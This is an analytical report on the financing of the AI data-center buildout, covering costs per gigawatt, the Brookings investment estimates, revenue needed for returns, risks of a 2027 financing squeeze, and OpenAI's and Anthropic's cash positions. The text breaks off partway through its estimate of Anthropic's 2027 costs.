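# What a 2027 AI financing squeeze would mean for frontier compute growth

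## What does frontier computing cost, and who pays for it?

The companies building data centers for the most advanced AI can no longer cover the cost from their own business. In a Brookings Institution paper, *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) projects that Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet will together spend more than $800 billion on buildings, chips and other long-lived assets in 2026, which would exceed the cash from their operations for the first time. Outside investors and lenders increasingly make up the difference. This report examines what would happen to AI development if they were unwilling to do so in 2027.

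### What labs use computing for

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Its main expense is compute, meaning the computing work that AI chips do or the capacity to do it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates from press reports that Anthropic had about $9.7 billion in expenses in 2025, including $6.8 billion for compute. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

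Work on a new model begins with experiments. Researchers train small models to find out which ideas work, generate artificial training data, and train some models that the company never releases. The lab then carries out the final training run, the computation that produces the finished model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that these runs took less than a quarter of research compute spending at each of the three companies they studied. After releasing the model, the lab runs it to answer users or do work for them, which is called inference. A lab can postpone experiments, but it can't postpone inference without turning away paying customers.

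### The price of a campus

Van Nieuwerburgh prices a representative training campus that draws 200 megawatts (MW), about as much electricity as 170,000 American households use. The building costs $2.2 billion, a figure Van Nieuwerburgh derived in an earlier draft, from March 2026, using a construction cost of $11 million per MW. Substations, transmission upgrades and the grid connection add $0.4 billion, and computing equipment adds $5.6 billion, for a total of $8.2 billion. Large AI data centers are usually measured in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts. Five such campuses draw one GW, so one GW costs about $41 billion.

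The two drafts calculate the equipment figure differently. In March, Van Nieuwerburgh assumed that 70 percent of the campus's capacity, or 140 MW, would serve training chips at $40 million per MW. The September draft uses the number of racks, the cabinets that hold 72 Nvidia chips each. Cooling and other overheads take a sixth of the 200 MW, and the remaining 167 MW can run about 1,170 racks at 142 kilowatts each. At $4 million per rack, the racks cost about $4.7 billion, which leaves $0.9 billion for networking, storage and other equipment.

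Other estimates fall above and below $41 billion, partly because analysts define a gigawatt differently. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical cost of $44 billion per GW of power that reaches the servers, but closer to $30 billion per GW that the whole site draws. Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate is higher on both measures, with his campus costing about $49 billion per GW of server power. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), an Investing.com report, gives estimates of $35 billion from the brokerage Bernstein and $50–60 billion from Nvidia, the dominant seller of AI chips. Bernstein thought Nvidia's figure was probably based on later, more expensive hardware. The $41 billion is a 2025 price that rises by about 4 percent a year, according to 许's *史上最大投资潮*, a Chinese report on a Brookings podcast with Van Nieuwerburgh. At that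 rate, it would be about $44 billion in 2027.

All these figures cover only the cost of opening a campus. About two-thirds of the money buys equipment that ages quickly. Cloud companies now expect servers to last five or six years (Cooper 2026, *Hyperscaler depreciation*), and a better generation of chips can make old ones uncompetitive sooner. The building and its grid connection stay useful for much longer. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, a company that wants to keep 1 GW up to date must spend about another $28 billion on equipment every five or six years. Chips stored in a warehouse until power is available also lose value.

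### From the customer to the lender

Customers pay a lab for subscriptions or for each use of its models, and the lab pays a cloud company for compute. The cloud company may be a hyperscaler or a neocloud. Hyperscalers are internet and cloud firms that build or lease data centers on a huge scale (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle), though Meta uses its computing itself. Neoclouds are younger companies, such as CoreWeave, that mainly rent out AI computing. The cloud company typically owns the chips and often rents the building from a developer or a property fund. The building's owner is sometimes a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate company that exists for one deal. The owner has usually borrowed much of the construction cost and uses part of the rent to repay the loans with interest. The lenders are banks, bond investors and, increasingly, private credit funds, which lend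 investors' money directly.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that cloud partners own virtually all the compute capacity of OpenAI and Anthropic. One reason is that neither lab has a public credit rating, and Van Nieuwerburgh argues in the March draft that neither could support infrastructure borrowing on this scale alone. A hyperscaler can, because landlords and lenders trust it to pay rent for decades, and a lab that rents from one benefits indirectly from that trust. Google DeepMind doesn't have this problem because its parent, Alphabet, is a hyperscaler. SpaceX, which owns the lab xAI, builds data centers for its own models and rents some of the capacity to Anthropic and Google.

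Neoclouds have weaker credit and fewer assets than hyperscalers. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, leases essentially all of its 49 data centers, according to *Neoclouds*, an August 2026 article on the sector. Fluidstack, a much smaller one, operates five American sites and owns none of the buildings. Nvidia and Google guarantee rents in this market. Such a guarantee, called a backstop, is a promise by a stronger company to cover part of the lenders' losses if the tenant or borrower stops paying.

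In the March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh says hyperscalers buy most of the computing equipment with their own money, while lenders commonly finance 70 to 80 percent of the cost of the buildings and power supply. Lenders have good reason to prefer buildings, which will still be worth something when today's chips are obsolete. They have also begun to lend against chips, which exposes them much more to how quickly the hardware loses value.

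Money that passes along this chain can be counted more than once. Newton (2026), in *Follow the Money*, an investor's map of the industry, separates outside money from money that AI companies pay each other. When Nvidia invests in a neocloud and the neocloud buys Nvidia chips, both firms record a transaction, but no new money has entered the industry. Outside money consists of what customers pay, what investors and lenders put in, and the profits that companies like Google bring from older businesses such as advertising. Using figures from the first half of 2026, many of them estimates, Newton puts customers' payments for AI at $116–140 billion a year. The hyperscalers planned to spend $775 billion on data centers and equipment in 2026. Revenue is growing fast, but for now most of the money for construction has to come from sources other than AI's customers.

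### Why a lab owes a yearly bill

A lab that rents 1 GW makes yearly payments instead of paying $41 billion up front. Those payments must let the owner recover the purchase price, plus a return on the money tied up, before the equipment is obsolete. Economists calculate the yearly payment by multiplying the purchase price by a capital recovery factor, r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n), where r is the yearly cost of money and n is the asset's life in years. At 7 percent over five years the factor is 0.244, so each $1 billion of servers has to earn about $244 million a year.

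Epoch AI applies a factor of 0.24 to servers and networking and 0.13 to the facility. With running costs added, owning and operating 1 GW of computing equipment costs a hyperscaler about $8.5 billion a year. That figure rises to about $13 billion if the equipment lasts only three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. Electricity accounts for only about $0.6 billion a year on Epoch AI's inputs, so an owner with idle chips saves little by switching them off and has a strong incentive to rent them out cheaply instead.

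As a first estimate from the same formula, if the cost of borrowing rose from 7 to 10 percent, the factor for five-year servers would rise from 0.244 to 0.264, and the yearly charge would rise by about 8 percent. A lab in a hurry would probably pay that, but if lenders refused to lend at all, nobody would buy the servers and there would be nothing to rent.

Compute rents depend on scarcity as well as cost. *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025), a forum post, suggests that Anthropic's contract for Google's chips could mean about $12 billion a year for five years for some 1.2 GW, or $10 billion per GW per year, which is not far above an owner's cost. In August 2026 SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, expected SpaceX to charge $30–50 billion per GW per year for capacity it could deliver within three to five months. At that price, a customer renting a gigawatt would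 pay each year roughly what it costs to build one. Both figures are analysts' estimates rather than published prices, but the gap between them is wide enough to show how much some buyers will pay to avoid waiting.

Renting spreads the cost over time but doesn't reduce it. Five years at $10 billion a year comes to $50 billion, which is more than the $41 billion it cost to build the campus, and someone else still had to provide that $41 billion at the start.

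### Cash, profit and commitments

A company in this chain can be profitable and short of cash in the same year. For example, a hypothetical cloud company receives $100 million from customers and spends $40 million on staff, electricity and rent. Its operating cash flow, the cash its ordinary business brings in before it buys long-lived assets, is $60 million. In the same year it buys servers for $150 million. This capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips, leaves the company $90 million short, which it has to borrow, raise from investors or take from savings.

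The company's accounts nevertheless show a profit. Accountants spread the $150 million over the five years they expect the servers to last, and count $30 million of it as this year's depreciation cost. Before interest and tax, profit is $100 million minus $40 million minus $30 million, or $30 million.

Suppose a lab agrees to rent those servers for $50 million a year for five years. It now has a $250 million compute commitment, which is a contract to pay for computing capacity in future years. It has bought nothing and borrowed nothing, so its capital expenditure and debt are both zero. In the first year, it receives $70 million from customers and spends $50 million on rent and $40 million on staff and other costs. Its operating cash flow is minus $20 million, which investors must cover, and it still owes $200 million for the remaining four years.

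In the summer of 2026, Amazon was in much the same position as the invented cloud company. Its second-quarter results beat forecasts by a wide margin (Chang, 2026, *AI's payback math*), but its free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital expenditure) over the previous twelve months turned negative for the first time since 2023.

Much of the public argument has been about depreciation. The investor Michael Burry accuses the large technology companies of assuming that their chips last too long, and estimates that they will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which costs $10,000 a year if depreciated over four years but $5,000 a year over eight, so the longer assumption raises profits though nothing real has changed. Cooper does not find the companies' estimates unreasonable,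 since accounting rules ask how long each firm itself expects to use a machine, and firms have different plans. In early 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of AI, while in the same reporting season Meta lengthened the assumed life of most of its own to five and a half. The dispute matters only indirectly to a company that needs money in 2027. It spent the cash when it bought the chips, and changing their assumed life does not recover any of it, but investors who lose faith in reported profits may be slower to provide more.

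Compute commitments vary in how binding they are. Newton describes most of the leading labs' contracts as take-or-pay, meaning the lab pays whether or not it uses the capacity. These contracts do not appear as debt on a balance sheet, yet other companies have used them as something close to collateral when raising money to build. Anthropic's deal for the output of xAI's Colossus 1 data center is much less binding. It costs $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. The deal is one of Anthropic's larger obligations if it runs to the end, but Anthropic is only committed to paying for the notice period, which comes to under $4 billion.

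### When money is the binding constraint

A financing squeeze occurs when investors and lenders supply less money, at prices borrowers can pay, than planned projects need. Whether it reduces the amount of computing depends on what else is scarce. If there is money for 10 GW of new data centers, chips for 8, power for 6 and customers for 12, companies will build 6 GW. Power is then the binding constraint, the shortage that determines how much gets built. If funding falls to enough for 7 GW, companies will still build 6. If it falls to enough for only 5, money becomes the binding constraint and companies will build 1 GW less.

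*The AI Power Surge*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, treats financing, hardware and electric power as the three possible limits on the buildout. Evidence from 2026 points mostly to hardware and power. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft calls electricity the binding constraint in many locations, because grid connections and permits can take several years. The shortage looks less severe nationally. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that American AI data centers will need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027, and the upper figure is about 5 percent of average US generating capacity. The difficulty is getting enough power to a particular site by a particular month. Demand was not the limit in mid-2026. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, appeared to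 be growing much faster than supply. The rents that SemiAnalysis expects SpaceX to charge are also consistent with strong demand, since customers short of money would not pay a year's construction cost to get their chips a few months early.

The four limits also affect each other. A shortage of chips raises their price, so each gigawatt needs more financing. A company with enough money can get around a slow grid connection, for instance by installing generators on the site. Lenders look at demand several years ahead, so doubts about customers in 2029 can lead them to stop lending in 2027, even while every existing chip is busy. Different companies can also face different limits at the same time. A hyperscaler may have cash for a campus but no grid connection, while a neocloud with a connected site can't find a lender.

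## What does the Brookings paper say, and does it predict a squeeze in 2027?

In the Brookings paper, Van Nieuwerburgh estimates how much money the American buildout needs and describes who is supplying it. He considers the financing risky and expects the industry to overbuild eventually, but press reports of his September 2026 briefing don't mention a year. Sebastian Mallaby, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, makes the clearest forecast of trouble in 2027, but only for OpenAI.

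### From gigawatts to $10.3 trillion

Van Nieuwerburgh multiplies the capacity of data center projects in the pipeline by a price per gigawatt and compares the total with GDP. He estimates that builders will finish 183 GW in the United States by 2032 and another 118 GW after that. This work requires about $10.3 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.63 percent of GDP per year. The country has about 57 GW of data centers today, according to the Reuters report *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says* (Schneider, 2026). Another 183 GW would more than quadruple that and add about as much electricity demand as all American homes combined.

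At the 2025 price of $41 billion per GW, 183 GW would cost only $7.5 trillion. The total is higher because the price rises 4 percent a year, to about $54 billion per GW in 2032, and because builders will spend money before 2032 on campuses that open later. If builders finished the same amount of capacity each year, the 183 GW would cost about $8.6 trillion, by a rough estimate. That leaves $1.7 trillion for the other 118 GW, about a quarter of their full price.

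The price per gigawatt is rising even though computing usually gets cheaper over time. Aaron Klein, a Brookings senior fellow, asked about this in *The $10 trillion question*, a Brookings podcast episode from October 2026. Van Nieuwerburgh replied that he measures data centers by their power, not by the calculations they perform. Better chips do more work per watt, but labs respond by training larger models, and customers find more uses for cheaper computing. Money and compute therefore don't rise and fall exactly together. A year with fewer new gigawatts could still add more computing than the year before if chips improved enough.

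The share of GDP depends somewhat on how fast the economy grows. 许 reports that it would be about 3.5 percent if GDP grew 5 percent a year before adjusting for inflation, and about 3 percent if AI raised growth after inflation to 4 percent. Even the lower figure exceeds the average for the railroads, the largest of the earlier American booms.

### What changed after March

Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft has a simpler calculation and a lower total. It uses data from the National Laboratory of the Rockies, which combines commercial lists of current, unfinished and planned data centers. From this data, he concluded that American capacity could grow by as much as 200 GW between 2026 and 2032, and multiplied that by $41 billion per GW.

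| | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New capacity | Up to 200 GW by 2032 | 183 GW by 2032, plus 118 GW finished later |
| Price per GW | $41 billion throughout | $41 billion in 2025, rising 4% a year |
| Investment, 2025–2032 | $8.2 trillion | $10.3 trillion |
| Average share of GDP | 2.8% | 3.63% |
| Railroads | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| Interstate highways | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| Telecoms and fiber | 0.8% | 1.1% |
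| Electrification | 1.1% | 0.5% |

The September draft has less capacity opening by 2032 than the March draft but higher total spending, because it includes rising prices and early spending on later projects. These two additions account for nearly all of the increase in spending as a share of GDP. Under the March draft's assumption of 5 percent GDP growth, the September total would still be about 3.5 percent of GDP.

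The historical figures also changed, and Van Nieuwerburgh warns against reading them too precisely. Records of the older booms don't all measure the same things. The railroad figures leave out locomotives and rolling stock, and in some years railroad investment exceeded 4 percent of GDP. As a share of GDP, the AI buildout would therefore exceed the railroads' average, but not necessarily their peak.

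The estimates show what the plans would cost if companies carried them out. In March only 36 GW was under construction, so builders had yet to start on at least 147 of the 183 GW and can still cancel or delay most of that. Van Nieuwerburgh acknowledges in the March draft that shortages of power and chips may keep some of it from being built. That draft also prices every planned data center as an AI training campus, although some will presumably run ordinary business software on cheaper equipment. But it leaves out the cost of replacing chips that wear out before 2032, and Schneider describes the 183 GW as a conservative estimate.

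### The move to outside money

In 2020 the five hyperscalers' capital spending came to about $97 billion. By 2025 it had more than quadrupled, passing $400 billion, and Van Nieuwerburgh expects it to roughly double again in 2026. Through 2024, the largest technology companies paid for most of their capital spending from operating cash flow, according to an article from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business.

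Hyperscalers that spend more than their operating cash flow can still draw on their savings and borrow on good credit. But the combined figure hides differences between the companies, because Alphabet's spare cash can't pay for Oracle's data centers. Capital expenditure also leaves out most of the rent hyperscalers have promised to pay. In the March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh cites a count by Moody's, a credit-rating agency, of about $970 billion in hyperscalers' lease commitments, of which $660 billion is off their balance sheets.

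How much the industry needs in 2027 is less clear. If all $1.2 trillion of the hyperscalers' capital expenditure in 2025 and 2026 counts toward the $10.3 trillion, the remaining $9.1 trillion comes to roughly $1.5 trillion a year from 2027 to 2032. But Van Nieuwerburgh also cites a lower estimate from Morgan Stanley, which expected in 2025 that hyperscalers' computing needs would require about $2.9 trillion over 2025–2028. Subtracting the same $1.2 trillion leaves about $850 billion a year for 2027 and 2028. Neither annual figure is a forecast, since hyperscalers also spend money abroad and on other businesses, and other companies build data centers too. Still, estimates of the money needed in 2027 could easily differ by a factor of nearly two, so it is hard to say how much lenders would have to withdraw before money became the binding constraint.

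Morgan Stanley expected more than half of its $2.9 trillion to come from outside capital. It projected that private credit funds would provide about $800 billion, or 70 percent of all the debt, and that company bonds and securitized loans would make up the rest.

### The $3.7 trillion test

Investors will keep funding AI only if they expect a return. Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that the AI industry will need about $3.7 trillion in annual revenue by 2032 to give investors a 10 percent return. That is roughly 9 percent of GDP, according to *AI's never-before-seen capital grab* (Brown 2026), an Axios report on the paper.

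A 10 percent return on $10.3 trillion is only about $1 trillion a year, but revenue also has to cover replacement equipment, electricity, staff and other costs. As a rough check, the capital recovery formula implies that $10.3 trillion of assets must earn about $2.2 trillion a year at that return, if equipment lasts five years and buildings last twenty. Electricity for 183 GW would add about $0.1 trillion at the price Epoch AI assumes. Compute made up about 70 percent of Anthropic's expenses in 2025, and if that were true of the whole industry, its total costs would be about $3.3 trillion a year. So $3.7 trillion looks reasonable for a buildout of this size.

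Van Nieuwerburgh puts the current combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at around $100 billion a year and concludes that it would have to grow by roughly 80 percent a year. Growing from $100 billion in 2026 to $3.7 trillion in 2032 requires about 82.5 percent a year (37^(1/6) ≈ 1.825). At exactly 80 percent, revenue would reach only $3.4 trillion.

On this path, revenue would be about $183 billion in 2027, $333 billion in 2028 and $1.1 trillion in 2030. In 2032 alone it would have to rise by $1.7 trillion. The early years are therefore by far the easiest, and the labs have recently grown faster than the path requires. Anthropic's annualized revenue passed $65 billion in the second quarter of 2026, compared with $4.6 billion for the whole of 2025, according to *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase* (Peck 2026). The labs could meet the 2027 figure comfortably and still fall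 far short by 2032. Investors would probably lose confidence over revenue in 2027 only if growth slowed sharply or they began to doubt that the labs could meet the later figures.

Two companies' revenue is too narrow a base for this test. The new data centers will also serve Google, Microsoft, Meta and businesses that run their own models. Some of the benefit won't appear as AI revenue, as when Meta uses AI to choose which advertisements people see. But even from a wider base, revenue would have to grow quickly. *The 4 trillion dollar AI data center debt wave*, a blog post by the investor Tunguz, starts from roughly $150 billion. Reaching $3.7 trillion by 2032 would then take growth of 71 percent a year. Even if AI already brought in $325 billion, it would take 50 percent a year.

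Tunguz gets 55 percent a year, mostly because he uses a lower target of $1.35 trillion in five years. He puts current growth at 37 percent for Amazon's cloud business, 43 percent for Microsoft's and 82 percent for Google's. Only Google's is growing as fast as Van Nieuwerburgh's test requires, though these businesses also sell a lot of ordinary cloud computing, which probably grows more slowly than AI.

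The size of the target is harder to dismiss than the growth rate. The bond investor PIMCO calculates in *The economics of AI scale* that 4.9 billion users paying $20 a month would bring in about $1.2 trillion a year. To reach $3.7 trillion, each user would have to pay about $63 a month. That is implausible for most of the world's population, so most of the money would have to come from businesses, probably for work they now pay people to do.

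However, the industry needs $3.7 trillion only if it completes the whole buildout. If companies invested half as much, they would need roughly half the revenue, which would have to grow from $100 billion by an average of about 63 percent a year. Companies would also have several years to notice a shortfall. If revenue disappointed in 2027, they would have reason to cancel campuses planned for 2030 before closing any that had already opened.

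Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings, economists at Stanford, compared spending with revenue in a different way and were also pessimistic. Peck reports that they found a gap of nearly $1 trillion between what the five hyperscalers and SpaceX had spent since 2024 and what those companies had earned from AI. Some gap is normal in a construction boom, because companies pay for a data center before it earns anything, and data centers that opened in 2026 should earn money for years. But the companies don't have long to close the gap before their chips are obsolete.

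Bernstein and Cummings also concluded, in Peck's words, that the companies would need to triple or quadruple AI revenue "next year and every year after that for the next decade". They presumably mean that revenue must be three or four times its present level in each of those years, since tripling it ten times would require an impossible increase of about 59,000-fold. On that reading, their target for 2027 is higher than the one in Van Nieuwerburgh's path, where revenue rises by only about 83 percent in the first year. Their calculation also assumes that the cost of capital doesn't rise much, although interest rates were rising when they published it. They expect investors to lose patience if revenue falls short, but Peck doesn't say when. Analysts at Goldman Sachs agree that the hyperscalers' AI revenue is still too low to break even on capital expenditure, but are more optimistic about the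 eventual return.

### How the financing could fail

The way companies have paid for the buildout adds to Van Nieuwerburgh's concern about revenue. Many large data centers have a single tenant, usually a hyperscaler, and the hyperscalers depend on a small number of labs and large business customers. If demand for AI fell, a hyperscaler might move its work from rented buildings into its own. The landlords would then lose their only tenant when few others wanted the space.

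The loans also last much longer than anyone can predict how the technology will change. New chips may need more power and cooling than an old building can supply, and some work could move from large data centers to phones or local machines. The owner may also have to pay interest before it receives the expected rent if the grid connection or the chips arrive late. Shortages would help the owners of finished data centers, though, because they would face less competition.

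Heavy borrowing leaves little margin for error. Debt covers about 90 percent of the cost of Meta's Hyperion project, Van Nieuwerburgh's main example. With that much debt, 许 reports, a 10 percent fall in a project's cash flow could wipe out the owners' investment. A larger fall would start to cost the lenders money. Lenders are better protected when debt covers the more usual 70 to 80 percent, because the owners' investment can absorb larger losses.

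It is also hard to tell who would bear the losses. Companies can guarantee a project's debts or promise to rent a building without reporting the full obligation on their balance sheets. According to 许, Van Nieuwerburgh's preliminary count is about $1.4 trillion of debt issued through such structures, about half of it held by banks. In the March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh also cites early evidence from the economists Pedro Gete and Amparo Mercader that some lenders make data center mortgages in order to sell them, which gives those lenders less reason to check whether borrowers can repay.

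In the March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh estimated the beta of data center property companies, which measures how strongly their shares move with the American stock market. It rose from about 0.5 to about 1 in recent years, so a 10 percent fall in the market now tends to come with a fall of about 10 percent in these shares, compared with about 5 percent before. Investors who bought data centers as a safe alternative to technology shares have less protection than they may think. A stock market fall could also make it harder for these companies to raise money just as their tenants were cutting back.

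Still, Van Nieuwerburgh does not predict a crisis. "These developments do not imply that financial distress is imminent," he writes in a passage Schneider quotes, adding that rapid growth and busy data centers could generate stable income. In the March draft he calls it premature to conclude that the sector poses a risk to the financial system as a whole. In September he told reporters that the opacity of the SPVs was "somewhat reminiscent" of the subprime mortgage crisis, but on the podcast he described an important difference. Most data center deals use long-term debt to pay for long-term assets, while the investment vehicles that failed in the subprime crisis bought long-term mortgages with short-term loans and collapsed when lenders refused to renew the loans.

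If a project already has loans that run until the 2040s, nervous lenders can't easily demand their money back. A squeeze in 2027 would therefore mostly affect companies that needed new loans, including those with half-finished campuses. This protection is incomplete because private credit funds rely partly on credit lines from banks.

The Chicago Booth article describes a stress test that supports the same conclusion. The analysis maps how much of the financing depends on the same cash flows and concludes that this is not a repeat of 2008–09, because the investors who would take the first losses are mostly outside the regulated banking system. Losses could still reach $140 billion, and could grow as lending expands. This is compatible with Van Nieuwerburgh's finding that banks hold about half of the debt, since a bank can lend heavily to a project and still be among the last to lose money.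 But losses outside the banks would also affect AI companies, because the funds that took them would have less to invest in the next data center.

### Where the 2027 date comes from

There is no forecast of a 2027 squeeze in the September draft's abstract or introduction, the March draft, the Reuters and Axios reports on the paper, or 许's account of the podcast. The important dates in these texts are 2026, when capital expenditure passes operating cash flow, and 2032, when the estimates end. Van Nieuwerburgh reissued the paper through the National Bureau of Economic Research in October 2026.

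Van Nieuwerburgh's comments to reporters in September suggest that he expected money to remain available for some time. Brown reports that he described the companies as so eager to build that higher interest rates would not deter them much. He worried that plentiful outside capital would let construction get ahead of demand. "Sooner or later, we're going to have oversupply," he said, and prices would then collapse, as they do in other property cycles. Lenders would presumably pull back then, so a squeeze would follow overbuilding. Demand for AI computing still appeared to exceed supply in mid-2026, so oversupply would have to develop quickly to cause a squeeze in 2027.

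A separate reason to watch 2027 is the timing of labs' payments for computing they have already ordered. The Gradient Flow newsletter article *The AI Boom's Hidden Payment Schedule* explains that payments under a take-or-pay contract usually begin when the data center is ready. A gigawatt-scale data center can take 24 to 36 months to build. The labs signed many large contracts in 2025 and 2026, and much of the cost falls due in 2027 and 2028.

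A lab that ordered a new campus in mid-2025 would start paying for it between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and a lab that ordered one at the end of 2026 would start between late 2028 and late 2029. On this schedule, the bills would start to climb in 2027 and be higher in the following years. Construction delays would push them back further. The schedule shows only when labs will need money, and is not evidence that investors will refuse to provide it.

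Mallaby did predict that investors might refuse. In January 2026 he forecast that OpenAI could run out of money within 18 months, by about July 2027. Early that year IFR, a capital markets publication, quoted a similar prediction from him, which he called a guess: in 2026 "maybe they squeak through and next year they hit the wall".

Mallaby doubted that investors would keep giving OpenAI enormous sums year after year. The company had raised more than $60 billion since 2015, IFR reported, including $41 billion in 2025 in the largest funding round ever. It was on course to spend the last of that in 2026 and was still some years from making a profit, so it would need another enormous round, and probably more after that. Mallaby described the AI race as an experiment in the depth of capital markets as well as in technology.

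The forecast is useful because it has a date and can turn out to be wrong. But it depends on OpenAI failing to raise enough new money, and an investor who put in another $40 billion could postpone the problem by a year or more. Mallaby's reasoning also applies less well to the rest of the industry. Alphabet can pay for much of its AI work with profits from advertising, and a lab whose revenue was growing faster than its costs would need less money from investors.

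OpenAI could therefore run short of money without causing a financing squeeze across the industry. If other labs wanted and could pay for its computing capacity, the data centers would stay busy and their owners could keep repaying their loans. The effects would spread if OpenAI's troubles made lenders doubt the other labs too, or if so much capacity came onto the market that rents fell. Van Nieuwerburgh's warning about relying on a few tenants would then apply, because data center owners have borrowed against rents that ultimately depend on what a handful of AI companies can pay.

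## How large is the cash gap at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2027?

Anthropic probably has enough cash to get through 2027 without raising more. OpenAI expects to spend about $40 billion more than it takes in that year, and could probably cover that with money it has already raised, provided its revenue triples. If its revenue grew by only 50%, the gap would be more than twice as large and OpenAI might run out of cash before the end of the year.

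The evidence on Anthropic is much better than the evidence on OpenAI because Anthropic had to publish its accounts before its initial public offering (IPO) in November 2026. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from journalists who have spoken to insiders or seen investor presentations. In the tables, "filed" marks figures from Anthropic's securities filings and stock sale notices, "reported" marks figures from the press, and "estimated" marks figures calculated from the other two.

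### Anthropic's losses and its cash

Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17 billion in the third, about twelve times what it had been a year before (Nolan, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). Its net loss in the third quarter was $23.3 billion, but very little of that was cash. About $21.9 billion came from a rise in the value of convertible notes and similar contracts (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026). Investors can exchange these notes for shares, which become more valuable as Anthropic does. Anthropic records that increase as an expense even though it pays nobody. Such adjustments made up $94 billion of its $104 billion net loss in the first nine months of the year (AP, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*,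 2026).

The operating loss, which excludes these adjustments, was only $567 million. It includes about $2 billion in non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations and roughly $1 billion in stock-based pay. Without those two items, Anthropic made an adjusted operating profit of $2.5 billion, or 15 percent of revenue, compared with 19 percent in the second quarter.

The margin fell because compute costs grew faster than revenue. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts third-quarter spending on compute and infrastructure at $9.9 billion, up about 77 percent from the previous quarter, while revenue rose 47 percent. Revenue per dollar of compute therefore fell from $2.07 to about $1.72. About $5 billion of the spending was for short-term capacity (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic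 says in the filing that this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts, and that it plans to switch as long-term capacity becomes available.

Anthropic's ordinary business was nevertheless bringing in cash. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, puts Anthropic's operating cash flow at $6.6 billion for the first nine months of 2026, compared with minus $2 billion a year earlier. These figures exclude spending on long-lived assets.

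### What the November share sale raised

News organizations including NPR (Ruwitch 2026, *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand*) reported that Anthropic's IPO raised a record $81.3 billion. That figure covers all 980 million shares in the original offer, at $83 each. Anthropic (2026) disclosed when it set the price that about 24 million of those shares belonged to existing shareholders, so the company's own portion was $79.4 billion.

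Anthropic ended up with considerably more. The banks that ran the IPO used their option to buy another 147 million shares, which raised the company's part of the proceeds to $91.6 billion, and a private sale at the same price brought in $26 billion (overfeed.news, *Anthropic announces closing of initial public offering*, 2026). Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees and expenses (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026).

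Anthropic's costs in the third quarter, excluding the donation charges and stock pay, were about $14.5 billion, or $4.8 billion a month. At that rate, $117 billion would cover about 24 months of spending even if customers paid nothing, and the original $81.3 billion would cover 17. But Anthropic's costs are rising quickly, and if it spends about $110 billion in 2027, as estimated below, the same sums would last 13 and 9 months respectively.

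Anthropic already had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. With the new money, it would have about $249 billion, assuming it roughly broke even in the fourth quarter.

Anthropic can also borrow or raise more. It had an unused credit line of $14.8 billion. Google had agreed to provide up to $20 billion more under certain conditions, but it bought about $10 billion of stock in November, leaving $10 billion. Amazon may invest up to another $20 billion if Anthropic reaches certain milestones, according to InterCapital, an investment firm.

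The chip company Broadcom lets Anthropic pay rent on chips with up to $42 billion of notes that carry 9 percent interest, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic adds the interest to the debt instead of paying it in cash. If it paid $10 billion of rent this way, it would owe about $15.4 billion after five years. The notes could reduce the cash Anthropic needs in 2027 but increase what it has to repay in later years.

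Rijo reports that Google can tie its funding to revenue targets, so if Anthropic's sales fell, it could lose access to some of this money when it most needed it. The $249 billion doesn't carry this risk because Anthropic already has it.

### Anthropic's bills in 2027

Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. That is more than thirteen times its annualized third-quarter revenue, but the payments are spread over almost two decades. EconoTimes reports that $69.8 billion is due in the twelve months from October 2026, and about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all of the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

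The filing has no separate total for 2027. If Anthropic pays the $69.8 billion for the first twelve months evenly, about $52 billion of it falls between January and September. If the $447.5 billion includes that first year, $378 billion remains for the following 39 months, or about $29 billion a quarter. Adding one quarter at that rate gives about $81 billion for 2027. The figure could be somewhat lower if payments rise gradually after September or if suppliers deliver late.

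Anthropic might also buy more compute than it has committed to. Continuing to rent short-term capacity at the third-quarter rate would add about $20 billion, bringing the total to about $100 billion. Anthropic expects to pay another $150–175 billion under arrangements with no fixed price, but most of that is for Google chips from 2028 to 2031.

The remaining costs include staff, offices and marketing. Excluding the non-cash items, they came to about $4.6 billion in the third quarter, or nearly $19 billion a year at that rate. A range of $20–40 billion for 2027 covers anything from almost no growth to a doubling.

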